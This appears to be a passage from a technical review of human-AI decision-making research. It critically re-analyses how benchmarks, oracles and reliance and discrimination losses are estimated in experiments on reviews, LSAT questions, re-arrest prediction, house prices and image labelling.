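The unaided answers came from a separate control group. Guo and colleagues' formal description of the task treats the human's answer to a review as a random draw from people's answers to that review. Since Lai and Tan assigned participants to conditions at random, the control group is a fair stand-in on average, and the better-alone score and the benchmark should be about right. The reliance level is more of a problem, because it compares a participant's final answer with a control participant's answer. A participant who ignored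 the AI and guessed would agree with it on half of the reviews where the control participant had disagreed with it, giving a measured reliance level of 50% instead of zero. This makes the division into reliance loss and discrimination loss doubtful for this experiment.

### Law-school test questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, wanted an AI about as accurate as people, because earlier studies had mostly used AI systems that were much better. One task had 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 13 right (65%), and people in a pilot study averaged 67%.

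About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw short written arguments for the AI's answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two answers depending on the AI's confidence. Participants earned 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses for high totals.

Every group with AI help achieved complementarity, scoring higher than both the AI and the unaided group. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored about a fifth higher than people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores further. Explaining only the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues saw as a sign of over-reliance.

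Guo and colleagues confirmed the complementarity but found that participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, but this only slightly reduced their performance, and discrimination loss made up most of the shortfall. On this evidence, making people generally more sceptical of the AI would barely improve their performance. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the AI tends to be right, instead of ones that only describe how it reached its answer.

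Following the AI too often may lower the score only slightly, partly because each question has four options. The human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and following the AI on such a question raises the reliance level without lowering the score.

The unaided answers again came from a separate group. Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer before giving their own, although the screen showed it in a separate pane to encourage them to think first. Only 11% said they had mostly ignored the AI. Someone who solved a question independently and agreed with the AI would still count as having followed it if the answer from the unaided group was different. As with the hotel reviews, the estimate of the total shortfall is therefore more reliable than its division into two losses.

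### Predicting re-arrest

Only the third experiment has suitable unaided answers, and only for one of its two groups. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) showed online workers short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. The researchers sampled 3,523 offenders from a dataset of 117,464, and police had re-arrested 42% of the sample within three years. For each profile, participants estimated the chance of re-arrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction.

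One group saw the AI's risk estimate together with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise both answers. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that people who saw the AI's number at once stayed closer to it, a tendency known as anchoring that they had expected to find. The revised estimates of the group that answered first were closer to the AI's, and the two groups performed almost equally well. Even with AI help, participants did worse than the AI on every measure.

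In the re-analysis by Guo and colleagues, the AI's score was slightly higher in the group that saw its estimate at once. Both groups had the same AI, so the difference presumably comes from the profiles each group saw. If one group had easier profiles, equal scores don't mean the groups performed equally well. Relative to the better-alone score and the benchmark, the group that answered first did better. Guo and colleagues also found that this group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

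The comparison of reliance losses is shaky because only one group answered each profile before getting advice on it. The other group had no such answers on record, so its reliance levels depend on other people's answers.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. They scored both with the rule S = 1 − (a − θ)², where θ is 1 for re-arrest and 0 otherwise, and a is the participant's answer. This puts the two tasks on the same scale but does not make them equally hard. Someone who knows only the 42% re-arrest rate scores 0.756 by always answering 42%, but only 0.58 by always predicting no re-arrest. So even people who never looked at the profiles would show a large gap between the two tasks. The original paper contains better evidence of a problem with the yes-or-no answers, since participants often predicted re-arrest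 although they had put its chance well below 50%.

### How the estimated agent becomes an oracle

All of these results depend on an estimate of the benchmark. The formula for R requires the probability that each party is right given the signal. These probabilities are unknown in advance, so the researcher must estimate them from the experiment's own data by counting how often each party was right in the cases with each signal.

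Using counts to estimate the chance that the AI is right works if many cases share a signal, as in the loan example, where the agent saw only the two answers and whether the applicant had a salary. If the signal is instead the full application, and no two applications are the same, each count covers a single case, so the estimated chance is either 0% or 100%. An agent that treats these counts as the true joint distribution knows the outcome of every case. It follows the AI on the 24 disagreements where the AI is right and the human on the other 16, and scores 48 + 40 = 88, the same as the selection oracle.

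The losses also change, even though the participant's behavior is the same. An oracle held to the participant's reliance level must follow the AI on 30 disagreements, including 6 where it knows the AI is wrong, so it scores 82.

| | Agent sees employment | Agent estimated case by case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 76 | 88 |
| Headroom | 4 | 16 |
| Best score at the participant's reliance level | 74 | 82 |
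| Reliance loss | 50% | 37.5% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 60% |
| Share of headroom achieved | 10% | 2.5% |

With the oracle as the standard, the participant's main problem now appears to be discrimination instead of reliance. But by this standard even the informed agent from the left-hand column, which makes the best possible use of what it sees, has a discrimination loss of 50% and a reliance loss of 25%. Much of the measured discrimination loss is therefore due to bad luck.

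More data would solve the problem for loans, because the researcher would eventually find many similar applicants with different outcomes. It would not solve it for the LSAT questions. There, the same 20 questions came up again and again, but each has one correct answer and the AI always gave the same answer to it. An agent who knows the observed joint distribution knows which seven questions the AI got wrong. It follows the AI on the other 13 and the human on those seven, and scores

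R = 0.65 + 0.35h

where h is the share of people's unaided answers to the seven questions that were correct. If h is 60%, the benchmark is 86%. If people guess blindly among the four options, it is still almost 74%, which gives nearly nine points of headroom from guessing alone.

In principle, the text of an LSAT question determines its answer. A rational agent who knows how question texts relate to correct answers can solve every question, and scores less than 100% only because it must choose either the human's answer or the AI's, and both may be wrong. So even with unlimited data, the benchmark for this task would be the selection oracle. The discrimination loss then largely reflects how hard the questions are, since a person who can't tell which of two answers is right often can't solve the problem. In the re-arrest task, the profile doesn't determine the outcome, and the agent's perfect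 knowledge comes purely from the estimation method. Hotel reviews fall between these two cases. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review word for word, so the same text would be genuine in one place and fake in another.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the case-by-case estimate is an upper bound that overfits the data, and they state in a footnote that their main charts use it. They then check the results with a lower estimate.

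### Grouping similar cases

For the lower estimate, the researcher uses the k-means algorithm to sort the signals into k groups of similar ones, and the agent sees only which group each case belongs to. The researcher counts how often the human and the AI are right in each group, and the agent follows whichever is right more often. Hiding the differences within a group can't raise a rational agent's score, so the estimate is no higher than the true benchmark as long as the counts are reliable.

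The score depends heavily on the number of groups, k. In the loan example, the score is 72 with one group, 76 when applicants are divided by employment, and 88 with 100 groups of one applicant each. To choose k, Guo and colleagues form the groups on part of the data and test them on the rest. Increasing k raises the estimated score but also widens the gap between the scores on the two parts, a sign of overfitting, so they look for a k that balances a higher score against overfitting.

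This test may not work for the LSAT questions. If the split is between individual responses, as the description suggests, both parts contain the same 20 questions. An agent with a separate group for each question would do equally well on both parts, so the test would not detect that it had memorised the answers. Holding out whole questions would be safer, but there are only 20 to divide. The lower estimate for this task may therefore be too high.

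Another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks illustrates how much grouping can matter. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 42 of them (84%), unaided people averaged 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. If unaided people are 82% accurate in both halves, an agent who knows only which half a review is in should follow the AI where it is more confident and the human elsewhere, and would score 89%. A selection oracle would score about 97% if the human's and the AI's errors are independent.

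The team's 89% represents all of the headroom by the first standard but less than two fifths of it by the second. The first figure is only a rough guide. People probably also find the cases where the AI is less confident harder, which would lower the agent's score, but a finer confidence scale could raise it.

### What survives the lower estimate

Guo and colleagues write that the grouped results support all their conclusions. That is mostly true, but some of the conclusions never depended on the benchmark, and one is unclear.

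| Conclusion | Case-by-case estimate | Grouped estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews: AI alone beats every team | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel reviews: little headroom | Yes | Yes |
| LSAT: considerable headroom left | Yes | Yes |
| LSAT: mostly discrimination loss | Yes | Yes |
| Re-arrest: AI's own score differs between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Re-arrest: less reliance loss when people answer first | Yes | Contradictory |

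The AI's own score and the participants' scores are the same under both estimates, so the first and fifth conclusions hold under either. The conclusion that hotel reviews leave little room for improvement also holds, because the case-by-case estimate is, if anything, too high, and a lower benchmark would leave even less room.

The LSAT conclusions carry more risk because an inflated benchmark would favour both of them. It exaggerates the headroom and, as the loan example shows, can cause bad luck to be counted as discrimination loss. Both conclusions still hold with grouped signals, but the small number of questions makes this support weaker than it looks, and the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

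For re-arrest, reliance loss improved in the group that saw the AI's estimate immediately, according to the appendix text. But according to the label on the accompanying chart, the group that answered first did better, as in the main analysis. The claim that answering first improves reliance is therefore unsettled.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, without needing an estimated benchmark. It combined ten datasets, including the hotel reviews, the re-arrest predictions and Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, but not the LSAT questions. The human and the AI disagreed in about a third of all cases, made up of 21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where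 it was wrong.

These averages imply that people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements. Following the AI equally often but at random would have made them right in 45%, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But always following it would have made them right in 62%. Across these datasets, people lost a good deal of accuracy by following the AI too rarely, whereas on the LSAT questions they followed it slightly too often.

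Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. They propose instead letting a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decide whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The method requires no oracle, but it takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

### Answers that neither party gave

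Guo and colleagues describe their benchmark as an upper bound on any participant's expected score. This holds only if participants choose either their own initial answer or the AI's, which the experiments don't require. On an LSAT question, the AI may suggest A when the participant was leaning towards B. Reading the argument for A may lead the participant to notice a flaw in both answers and choose C. If C is correct, the participant scores a point that even the selection oracle can't get.

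The same can happen with yes-or-no questions when the human and the AI give the same wrong answer, as they do for 12 applicants in the loan example. Suppose the AI's explanation leads the participant to correct five of those shared mistakes without making new ones. The participant's expected score then rises from 72.4 to 77.4, above the informed agent's 76, and their discrimination loss becomes −85%.

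The problem is worse for probability estimates. Suppose that whenever the AI puts the chance of re-arrest at 70% and the person puts it at 30%, police re-arrest half of the offenders. Under the scoring rule from the re-analysis, either answer has an expected score of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for an answer of 50%. A participant can answer 50%, but the agent can only choose between the two estimates. The reliance level also stops making sense, because someone who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate has adopted neither. Fogliato and colleagues found that people moved their estimates substantially towards the AI's.

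Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit continuous answers and leave an extension to future work. Their results for the probability task are therefore the least secure of the three re-analyses. When answers are numbers, the average of two estimates can be more accurate than either, so a bound based on picking one may be far too low.

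## Estimating house prices

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) divide the possible improvement into a part that a team could get by choosing the better of the human's and the AI's answers on each case, and a part that requires an answer that neither gave. They measure both parts in two experiments, one on house prices and one on image recognition.

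### Dividing the possible improvement

Hemmer and colleagues measure performance by losses instead of scores. For a house price, the loss is the number of dollars by which the estimate misses, so a perfect estimate has a loss of zero. Their *complementarity potential* is the average loss of whichever party does better alone, which is also the gap between that party and an omniscient oracle.

Write l_H and l_AI for the human's and the AI's losses on a single case, and suppose the AI does better on average. The two parts of the potential are then

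inherent potential = average of max(0, l_AI − l_H)

collaborative potential = average of min(l_H, l_AI)

The inherent potential is the AI's loss minus the selection oracle's loss, and the collaborative potential is the loss that the selection oracle still has. The two add up to l_AI on every case, so their averages add up to the total.

In the paper's example, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that the AI also gets wrong. The potential is the AI's 13 errors. Choosing the right party each time would fix 8 of them, and fixing the other 5 would require an answer that neither gave.

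The *complementarity effect* is the improvement a real team achieves over the better party. Suppose the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone, so the effect is 4. The team adopted the human's right answer on 3 cases and found a right answer that neither party had on 3 more, but it got 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. Hemmer and colleagues count the first 3 cases as the inherent effect. They subtract the 2 new errors from the 3 new right answers, which leaves a collaborative effect of 1.

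### With and without a photograph

For the first experiment, Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI on listings of houses in Southern California to estimate the listing price from the street, city, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Online participants saw the same details for 15 houses, and one group also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. For each house, participants entered their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted the AI's figure as they thought best. Each received £5, and the best tenth received an extra £1. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded those with extreme estimates, which left 101 for the analysis.

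| Average error | No photograph | Photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Selection oracle | $120,085 | $101,110 |

Teams with the photograph beat the AI by $15,071, a statistically significant difference. Teams without it beat the AI by only $2,985, which could easily be chance. The test compares participants' errors with the AI's fixed error on 15 particular houses, so it is better evidence about other people than about other houses.

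The benefit of the photograph fits a theoretical result in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In that model, a person and an AI together can do better than either alone only if the AI is strong enough to help the person but not so strong that it should replace them. The more their information overlaps, the narrower this range of AI strength becomes.

With the photograph, teams achieved 24% of the headroom up to the selection oracle, but only 9% of the headroom up to perfect estimates. Both bounds are oracles because computing either requires the true prices. Participants learned the true price only for two practice houses and got no feedback on the 15 that counted. They had some clues about which estimate was better. They knew that the AI hadn't seen the photographs, and the screen showed a range for each AI estimate, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its predictions.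 A wide range suggests that the AI may be far off, but it doesn't show that the person is closer.

Hemmer and colleagues did not compute an informed-agent benchmark, and 15 houses are too few to estimate one well. But a rational agent with the same signals should do at least as well as the human-AI team, so its expected error on such houses should be at most about $148,000. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining $47,000 gap to the selection oracle anyone could have closed. Some of it is surely luck, since even a random guess is sometimes closer than the AI's estimate.

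### What the shares measure

Hemmer and colleagues report that participants realised 34% of the inherent potential without the photograph and 45% with it. They conclude that the photograph both increased the potential and helped people use more of it. The second conclusion is doubtful because the inherent effect includes only gains, on houses where the person's own estimate was better than the AI's. When a person keeps an estimate that is worse than the AI's, they count the loss in the collaborative effect.

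Someone who tosses a coin between the two estimates would therefore realise 50% of the inherent potential on average, and someone who ignores the AI would realise all of it. Both would also have a large negative collaborative effect, so the share of inherent potential realised means little by itself.

The collaborative effects were −$11,483 without the photograph and −$12,789 with it. These net losses were about 9% and 13% of what participants would have lost by keeping their own estimates wherever the AI was closer. Calculated from the published averages, those possible losses were $131,197 per house without the photograph and $99,400 with it, averaged over all 15 houses. So with the photograph, participants captured a larger share of the possible gains but also suffered a larger share of the possible losses, as would be expected if they simply gave more weight to their own estimates on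 every house. Doing so would still have been sensible, since the photograph had improved those estimates.

The collaborative effect is negative for a person who always submits either their own estimate or the AI's and sometimes chooses the worse one, so a negative value also doesn't mean that working together produced bad new answers. The preprint *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges that the set-up favours a negative value, because people tend to choose figures between their own estimate and the AI's.

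On three of the 15 houses, the average team error was lower than both the AI's error and the average human error. This can happen even if every participant either keeps their own estimate or adopts the AI's, so it doesn't prove Hemmer and colleagues' claim that teams found answers better than either party's. Suppose the AI misses by $50,000, one participant is exactly right, and another misses by $200,000. If the first keeps their own estimate and the second adopts the AI's, the team error averages $25,000, compared with $50,000 for the AI and $100,000 for the humans.

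### An AI that errs where people don't

In the second experiment, people and the AI had the same information but different abilities. Participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and airplane. They labelled each picture, saw the AI's label with no indication of its confidence, and could then change their answer. One group of 76 worked with an ordinary image classifier, and another of 68 worked with a "complementary" AI, trained on people's labels as well as the correct ones so that it would do better on pictures people find hard.

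| Error rate | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Team | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Selection oracle | 20.3% | 1.9% |

Each AI mislabelled 4 of the 15 pictures. People correctly labelled only 24% of the pictures that the ordinary AI got wrong, but 93% of those that the complementary AI got wrong. Both teams achieved complementarity, and the difference between them was large.

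Here the selection oracle is closer to something people could achieve. Someone who clearly recognises a dog has good reason to reject the label "car", and with 16 categories, lucky guesses add little to the oracle's accuracy. Participants with the complementary AI kept their own answer 89% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they ended up with the right answer roughly 60% of the time. Both rates are above the 50% that a coin toss would have given, so participants had a real ability to tell which answer was right.

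The size of the gain depends on the choice of pictures. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. The researchers picked 15 pictures on which the two were equally accurate but made different errors. This choice isolates the effect of complementary abilities but leaves out the accuracy lost through complementary training.

### When the average beats the better estimate

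Averaging the human's and the AI's price estimates can beat the selection oracle. If a house is worth $150,000 and the human estimates $100,000 while the AI estimates $200,000, each is off by $50,000. The selection oracle picks one of the two estimates, so it is also off by $50,000, while the average is exactly right.

Hemmer and colleagues say that the collaborative potential requires interaction, through which the parties learn from each other and generate new knowledge. In this example, neither party has learned anything, and a spreadsheet could have calculated the answer. For numerical estimates, then, the collaborative potential includes any gain from cancelling opposite errors as well as any gain from real insight.

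The informed agent can beat the selection oracle on such tasks. If the human's estimate is always 50 too low and the AI's is always 50 too high, an agent who knows this can average the two and get every price right. The selection oracle knows more about each house, but it always misses by 50 because it can only choose one of the two estimates.

### Measuring against the better estimate on each case

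Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, makes the selection oracle the standard that a team has to beat. Instead of comparing the team with the party that does better on average, Ferrario takes the lower loss on each case and then averages. The resulting measure is

Ψ = average of min(l_H, l_AI) − average team loss

and a team meets Ferrario's criterion only if Ψ is positive. This is at least as strict as the usual definition, because the better estimate on each case can't have a higher average loss than either party alone.

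In one of the paper's examples, the better party has an average loss of 2, but in every case one of the two parties has no loss. A team with an average loss of 1 is complementary by the usual definition, yet its Ψ is −1. If the team always picked the better estimate, its loss and Ψ would both be zero, so even perfect selection would only match Ferrario's standard.

The standard assumes a perfect choice between the two estimates in every case, so nobody can exceed it by following one party throughout or by switching between the two. Whichever estimate the team adopts in a case, its loss is at least the lower of the two losses, so its average loss is at least the average of those lower losses. Ferrario proves this for any task and any loss function.

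Ferrario argues that the stricter standard suits work where individual errors matter, such as medical diagnosis, and that the usual standard may be enough when the alternative is to use a single party for every decision. But the stricter standard relies on hindsight, because the selection oracle does. The house-price teams did worse by this standard when they had the photograph. Ψ fell from −$40,010 to −$46,899, although the average team error dropped by $12,086, because the selection oracle's error dropped by more.

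### Choosing a fixed weight

A team can exceed Ferrario's standard only by giving answers that neither party gave. The simplest way is to use a weighted average with the same weight on every case. Let e_H and e_AI be the signed errors, positive for estimates that are too high. If the human's estimate has weight w and the AI's has weight 1 − w, the team's error is w·e_H + (1 − w)·e_AI. Ferrario uses squared loss, under which the average loss is

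M(w) = M_AI − 2w(M_AI − P) + w²D

where M_AI is the AI's mean squared error, P is the average of e_H × e_AI, and D is the mean squared difference between the two estimates. This is a parabola in w, with its lowest point at

w* = (M_AI − P) / D

M(w*) = M_AI − (M_AI − P)² / D

If w* is below 0 or above 1, the best permitted weight is 0 or 1, which means following one party throughout and can't beat Ferrario's standard. The best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when P is lower than each party's mean squared error, and the weighted average then beats either party alone. To beat Ferrario's standard as well, M(w*) must be lower than the mean squared error from using the better estimate on each case.

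Two pairs of houses illustrate the difference. The errors are in thousands of dollars, and the best weight is one half in both pairs.

| | First house | Second house | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Errors on opposite sides** | | | |
| Human | −40 | −60 | 2,600 |
| AI | +60 | +40 | 2,600 |
| Better estimate | −40 | +40 | 1,600 |
| Average | +10 | −10 | 100 |
| **Errors on the same side** | | | |
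| Human | +60 | +10 | 1,850 |
| AI | +10 | +60 | 1,850 |
| Better estimate | +10 | +10 | 100 |
| Average | +35 | +35 | 1,225 |

In both pairs, the average beats the human and the AI, but it beats the better estimate only in the first pair, where the true price lies between the two estimates. When both estimates are too high or both are too low, any figure between them is at least as far from the truth as the closer estimate. A weighted average can therefore exceed the standard only if the true price lies between the estimates on some houses and the gains there outweigh the losses on the others.

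Ferrario illustrates the result with an AI trained on California house prices and simulated human estimates. When the human's departures from the AI's estimates were unrelated to the AI's errors or made them worse, the best weight on the human was zero. When the departures corrected the AI's errors but were too small, following the human entirely was best. Only larger corrections, which tended to overshoot the true price, made a weighted average better than the standard. Because the human estimates were simulated, the exercise confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real human errors have this pattern.

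*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate for combining the two to help, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models' errors run opposite to people's had little effect.

The best weight depends on hindsight if a researcher computes it from the same prices it is meant to predict. But it is a single number, so a team could estimate it from past sales and apply it to new ones. The selection oracle makes a separate choice for each house, and a team can't learn those choices from past sales.

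### More parties, and yes-or-no events

Ferrario uses trees to describe teams of more than two. Each leaf is one party's estimate, and each branching point combines two estimates into one. Suppose an expert, an assistant and an AI combine estimates by simple averaging. If the two people average their estimates first and then average the result with the AI's, the AI's estimate has half the total weight. If the assistant and the AI go first, the expert's estimate has half. The order doesn't matter if the team can adjust the weights at each step, since either tree can then produce the same final estimate. No tree helps a team that can only select one of the two estimates at each step, because its final answer is still one of the original estimates.

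Averaging can't exceed Ferrario's standard when the estimates are probabilities of a yes-or-no event. The outcome is 0 or 1, so it never lies between the two probabilities, and the better one is at least as close to the outcome as any weighted average of them. Ferrario shows that a rule can exceed the standard by giving a more extreme probability than either party did, which may be reasonable if each has separate evidence for the same conclusion.

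An answer can fail the standard without being poor. In the earlier re-arrest example, an answer of 50% scores 0.75 on average, which is the highest score anyone can expect if they know only the AI's estimate of 70% and the person's estimate of 30%. The selection oracle scores 0.91 because it picks 70% for people whom police will re-arrest and 30% for the others.

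## Labelling images with stated confidence

In the experiments on house prices and distorted pictures, participants combined the AI's answer with their own. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) instead used a statistical model to combine the answers. People and image classifiers labelled the same pictures separately, and the model then calculated the most likely label from both.

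The researchers took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck, and distorted each at four levels of noise. Each of 145 online participants labelled 200 of the resulting pictures and rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five classifiers, all standard designs from the 2010s, labelled every picture. A classifier gives a probability for each of the 16 categories, which is much more detailed than a participant's label and confidence rating.

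In the model, each party has a score for every category, and the correct category tends to get a higher one. The researchers could read the classifier's scores from its probabilities, but had to infer a person's scores from the label and the rating. The two parties' scores may be correlated, for example because the same blur misleads both. The researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the pictures, with their correct labels, and tested it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested it on every picture.

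| What the model uses besides the two labels | Least noise | Most noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Human's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| AI's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both, plus each party's typical mix-ups | 93.3% | 74.8% |

These accuracies are averages over the five classifiers. On the noisiest pictures, adding the human's confidence raises accuracy by 5.0 points for a model that has only the labels, but by just 1.5 points for one that already has the AI's confidence.

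### What a fitted rule can show

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the model gets no new signal about a picture. It makes better use of the signals from the row above by allowing for typical mix-ups, such as labelling cats as dogs, and this gains 0.6 to 2.6 points. The simpler rule in the row above was therefore at least that far below the informed-agent benchmark, apart from sampling error. The better rule may also be below it, but the experiment can't show by how much.

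*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that no rule can gain more from a signal than optimal use would, so a fitted rule's score is a lower estimate of the benchmark. If the rule beats the better of the human and the AI, complementarity is possible with those signals, but a rule that falls short doesn't rule it out, because a better rule might succeed.

This holds only when researchers test the rule on new cases, since it may overfit the ones it was trained on. The estimate also applies only to the signals the rule received. Steyvers and colleagues' model did not receive the pictures, so a person who sees both the picture and the AI's probabilities has more information and could beat the model's benchmark.

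Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, had already tried a simpler rule on the same set of images. It uses the human's label without a confidence rating. If the human says i, the rule gives category j a probability proportional to

φ_ij × m_j

where φ_ij is how often people give the label i to pictures of category j, and m_j is the AI's probability for j, corrected for overconfidence. The formula assumes that, once the true category is known, the human's label carries no information about the AI's probabilities. With one of the classifiers, the human alone was wrong on 10.0% of pictures, the AI alone on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.6%.

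So complementarity was possible, with at least 3.4 points of headroom. If the two parties' errors were independent, a selection oracle would be wrong on 1.1% of pictures, leaving 8.9 points of headroom. The benchmark for these signals may lie anywhere between those two figures. It could even exceed the selection oracle, because the rule can choose a label that neither party gave. Suppose the AI gives 50% to car, 45% to cat and 3% to dog, and the human says dog. If people call 10% of cats dogs but almost never call a car a dog, the rule may well answer cat.

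The error rate of a human-AI combination depends on the AI's confidence as well as its accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues rescaled a classifier's probabilities without changing any of its labels. The combination's error rate moved towards the classifier's when they made the classifier overconfident, and towards the human's when they made it underconfident. Both error rates were higher than with well-scaled probabilities.

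In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had people combine an AI's predictions with their own judgments. Each of 132 participants labelled 256 noisy pictures, saw the AI's probabilities for three quarters of them, and learned the correct answer after every picture. The paper compares their accuracy with a "theoretical upper bound", which is a selection oracle's score. Participants came close to this score, although the researchers say that no person could have followed the oracle's strategy. As in the earlier experiment with distorted pictures, this oracle is a fairly realistic standard because lucky guesses are rare. The feedback also gave participants a chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

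### A second human or an AI

Steyvers and colleagues call a human and an AI complementary only if together they outperform both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This is a stricter test than outperforming the better of the two working alone, and it is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to get a second opinion from a human or an AI.

Within their model, the answer depends on how strong each party is and how correlated their scores are. Let a_H and a_AI be the average amounts by which the correct category's score stands out for each party, σ the amount of noise, and ρ the correlation between the two parties' scores. The accuracy of the human–AI pair rises with

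r = (1/σ) · √[(a_H² + a_AI² − 2ρ·a_H·a_AI) / (1 − ρ²)]

For a pair of humans whose scores have correlation ρ_HH, this becomes (a_H/σ)·√[2/(1 + ρ_HH)], and the formula for two AIs has the same form.

The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a human and an AI, around 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two AIs. An AI's opinion therefore overlaps less with a person's than a second person's would, which can make up for lower accuracy. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues use for their predictions (0.33, 0.62 and 0.71 respectively), the formula implies that an AI weaker than the human must have at least 79% of the human's strength a_H for the mixed pair to beat two humans. A human weaker than the AI must have at least 72% of the AI's strength for the pair to beat two AIs. The weakest classifier, AlexNet, sometimes fell below the 79% threshold in the data, and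 a human paired with it then did worse than two humans.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the model to language models and again estimates the correlation from data. All these rules were learned from cases with known answers, and a team facing a new task may have no such cases.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) study what a rule can guarantee when nobody knows the joint distribution in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Two or more parties each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each party is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, and the score is the share of correct answers.

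Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate party, whatever the joint distribution. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. When the party it follows is at 50–50, the rule may choose either answer, but it must choose the same one every time. Majority voting, averaging and following the most confident party are therefore not reliable.

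An example with 32 cases shows how averaging can fail. Here are 16 of them:

| Human's forecast | AI's forecast | Cases | Correct answer | Average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 80% | 3 | No | 52.5% |
| 25% | 100% | 1 | Yes | 62.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 12 | Yes | 90% |

The other 16 cases are the same, but with the human's and the AI's forecasts swapped. Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the human forecasts 25% in four of the cases in the table, and one of those four is a yes.

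Each party alone gets 28 of the 32 right. Someone who averages the forecasts and answers yes above 50% gets only 26, because the average is wrong whenever one party says 25% and the other 80%. Following the more confident party gives the same answers. An informed agent knows that the correct answer is always no for this combination of forecasts, and gets all 32 right. Its entire advantage over averaging comes from knowing the joint distribution, since both methods use the same forecasts.

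Answering no to that combination would not make the rule safe, because one can construct another population of calibrated forecasts in which the correct answer for that combination is always yes. The proof applies this idea to any rule that doesn't always follow the same party. Suppose the rule overrides the human for some pair of forecasts. Peng and colleagues construct a group of cases with that pair in which the rule's answer is wrong. They then add cases with the opposite correct answer, which one party can't distinguish from the first group but the other recognises with certainty, until both parties' forecasts are calibrated. In this population, the rule does worse than the human and no better than the AI. Mixing this population with one in which the rule wrongly overrides the AI makes the rule do worse than both.

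The exception for certainty allows a limited way of combining the human's and the AI's answers. In the example, someone who follows the human except when the AI is 100% sure gets 29 right, one more than either party alone. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it may be poorly calibrated in the cases where the other party disagrees.

The informed-agent benchmark always equals or exceeds the better-alone score when the agent sees both parties' answers and can follow either. The theorem is consistent with this because it concerns choosing one rule for all joint distributions, while the informed agent chooses a rule for the distribution it knows. The theorem doesn't show that averaging usually fails, since the example was constructed to make it fail. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If the parties were scored by the squared error of their probabilities, the average would never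 do worse than the less accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to tasks with more than two categories, such as the image labelling above.

### What partial knowledge can secure

A decision-maker may know exactly how each source relates to the truth but not how the sources relate to each other. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that, with two possible states and two actions, such a decision-maker gets the highest guaranteed expected payoff by using the best single source and ignoring the rest.

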